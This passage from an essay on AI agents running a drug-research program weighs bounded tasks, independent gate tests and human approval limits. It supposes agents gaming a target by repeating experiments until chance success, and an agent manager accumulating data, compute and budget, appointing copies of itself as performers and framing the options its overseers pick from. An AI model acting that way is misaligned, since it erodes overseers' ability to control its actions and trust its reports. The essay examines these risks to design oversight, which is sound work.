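| Prepare for a human trial | Up to 2 | 18 months and $10 million | The drug works in a larger animal and passes the required safety tests |

Up to $42 million goes to the teams, and the other $8 million pays an independent laboratory to run the tests at each gate. The agents may read papers, run simulations and order experiments from an approved list, and a person at the laboratory checks each order. The agents may not contact patients, open accounts, hire other agents or see the samples reserved for the gates. Human researchers would need few of these rules written down.

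At the first gate, three of the eight teams pass, and the manager stops the other five. She had set aside $4 million for a fourth team in the next phase, so that money is now free. She notices that four of the failed teams relied on the same published data. The data may be wrong, or the agents may all have misread them in the same way. She can pay the laboratory to repeat the original measurement, or bring in a human team with a different idea. She can't work out which is better from the targets, so she has to use her judgment.

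In the second phase, one team's drug reduces scarring in mice by 45 percent, just short of the 50 percent target. The agents could improve the drug, or they could repeat the experiment until they got 50 percent by chance. Repeating the experiment fails at the gate, because the laboratory tests the drug once, on its own mice. The agents can also ask the manager to lower the target, but they can't lower it themselves. The manager may be right to agree if a 45 percent reduction would still help patients.

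After three years, one drug passes. The program ends and the operator shuts down the agents, though people are still dying of pulmonary fibrosis. In this version, the director and the next manager decide whether to pay for a human trial, look for a second drug or work on detecting the disease earlier, so the agents never have to consider the larger ambition.

### The agent as program manager

Suppose the agency also gives the manager's job to an agent. Drexler includes project management and resource allocation among the research tasks that AI could automate. The performers' tasks are as limited as before, but the manager's task is to reduce deaths from pulmonary fibrosis, and that task isn't complete until no one dies of the disease.

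The agent manager might conclude that poor data are holding the teams back and ask for access to hospital records. It might then ask for more computing power to analyze them, and later for a second program on early detection. A good human manager might make the same requests, and each could be justified. But through them the agent would steadily gather resources, which bounded tasks were supposed to prevent.

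The manager also chooses the performers. *Tools want to become agents* observes that an AI system planning the best use of its controller's resources will find that it is one of those resources. An agent manager could conclude, perhaps correctly, that copies of itself would do the research better than any other team. One model would then set the targets, do the work and recommend whether to continue.

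The limits ARPA agencies already place on human managers would help here, and an agency could add others. It could let the agent manager move up to $1 million between teams and order repeat tests. A person would still have to approve new targets, new permitted actions, any change to the final test and any use of the manager's own model as a performer. The agent's task would also be limited, for example to running this program for three years and then submitting three options for the next.

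That leaves the formal decision to people, but an agent would select and describe their options. Drexler thinks this is good enough because strategy, unlike tactics, depends more on quality than on speed. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can offer excellent options instead, and a person can take the time to choose. Branwen's account of computer chess is less encouraging. For a while, the strongest players were people who picked from moves that software suggested, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided their games.

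Chess is a poor guide to some of a director's choices. Winning games could show that the software was the better judge, because everyone agrees on what it means to win. No similar test can show whether an agency should spend its next $50 million on lungs or on kidneys, because the answer depends on what people value. The comparison works better for questions such as which protein looks most promising, and people may be wise to hand more of those over to software.

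The director's workload is a more immediate problem. A director with 20 programs that each reach one gate a year makes 20 such decisions. If agents bring each program to a gate every month, she makes 240 a year, or about one every working day, each based on a summary written by the agent whose program she is judging. She could easily end up approving whatever she receives. The agency could prevent this by limiting the number of gates to what she can review properly, but the agents would then sit idle for much of the year, and a competitor without a director would not have to wait.
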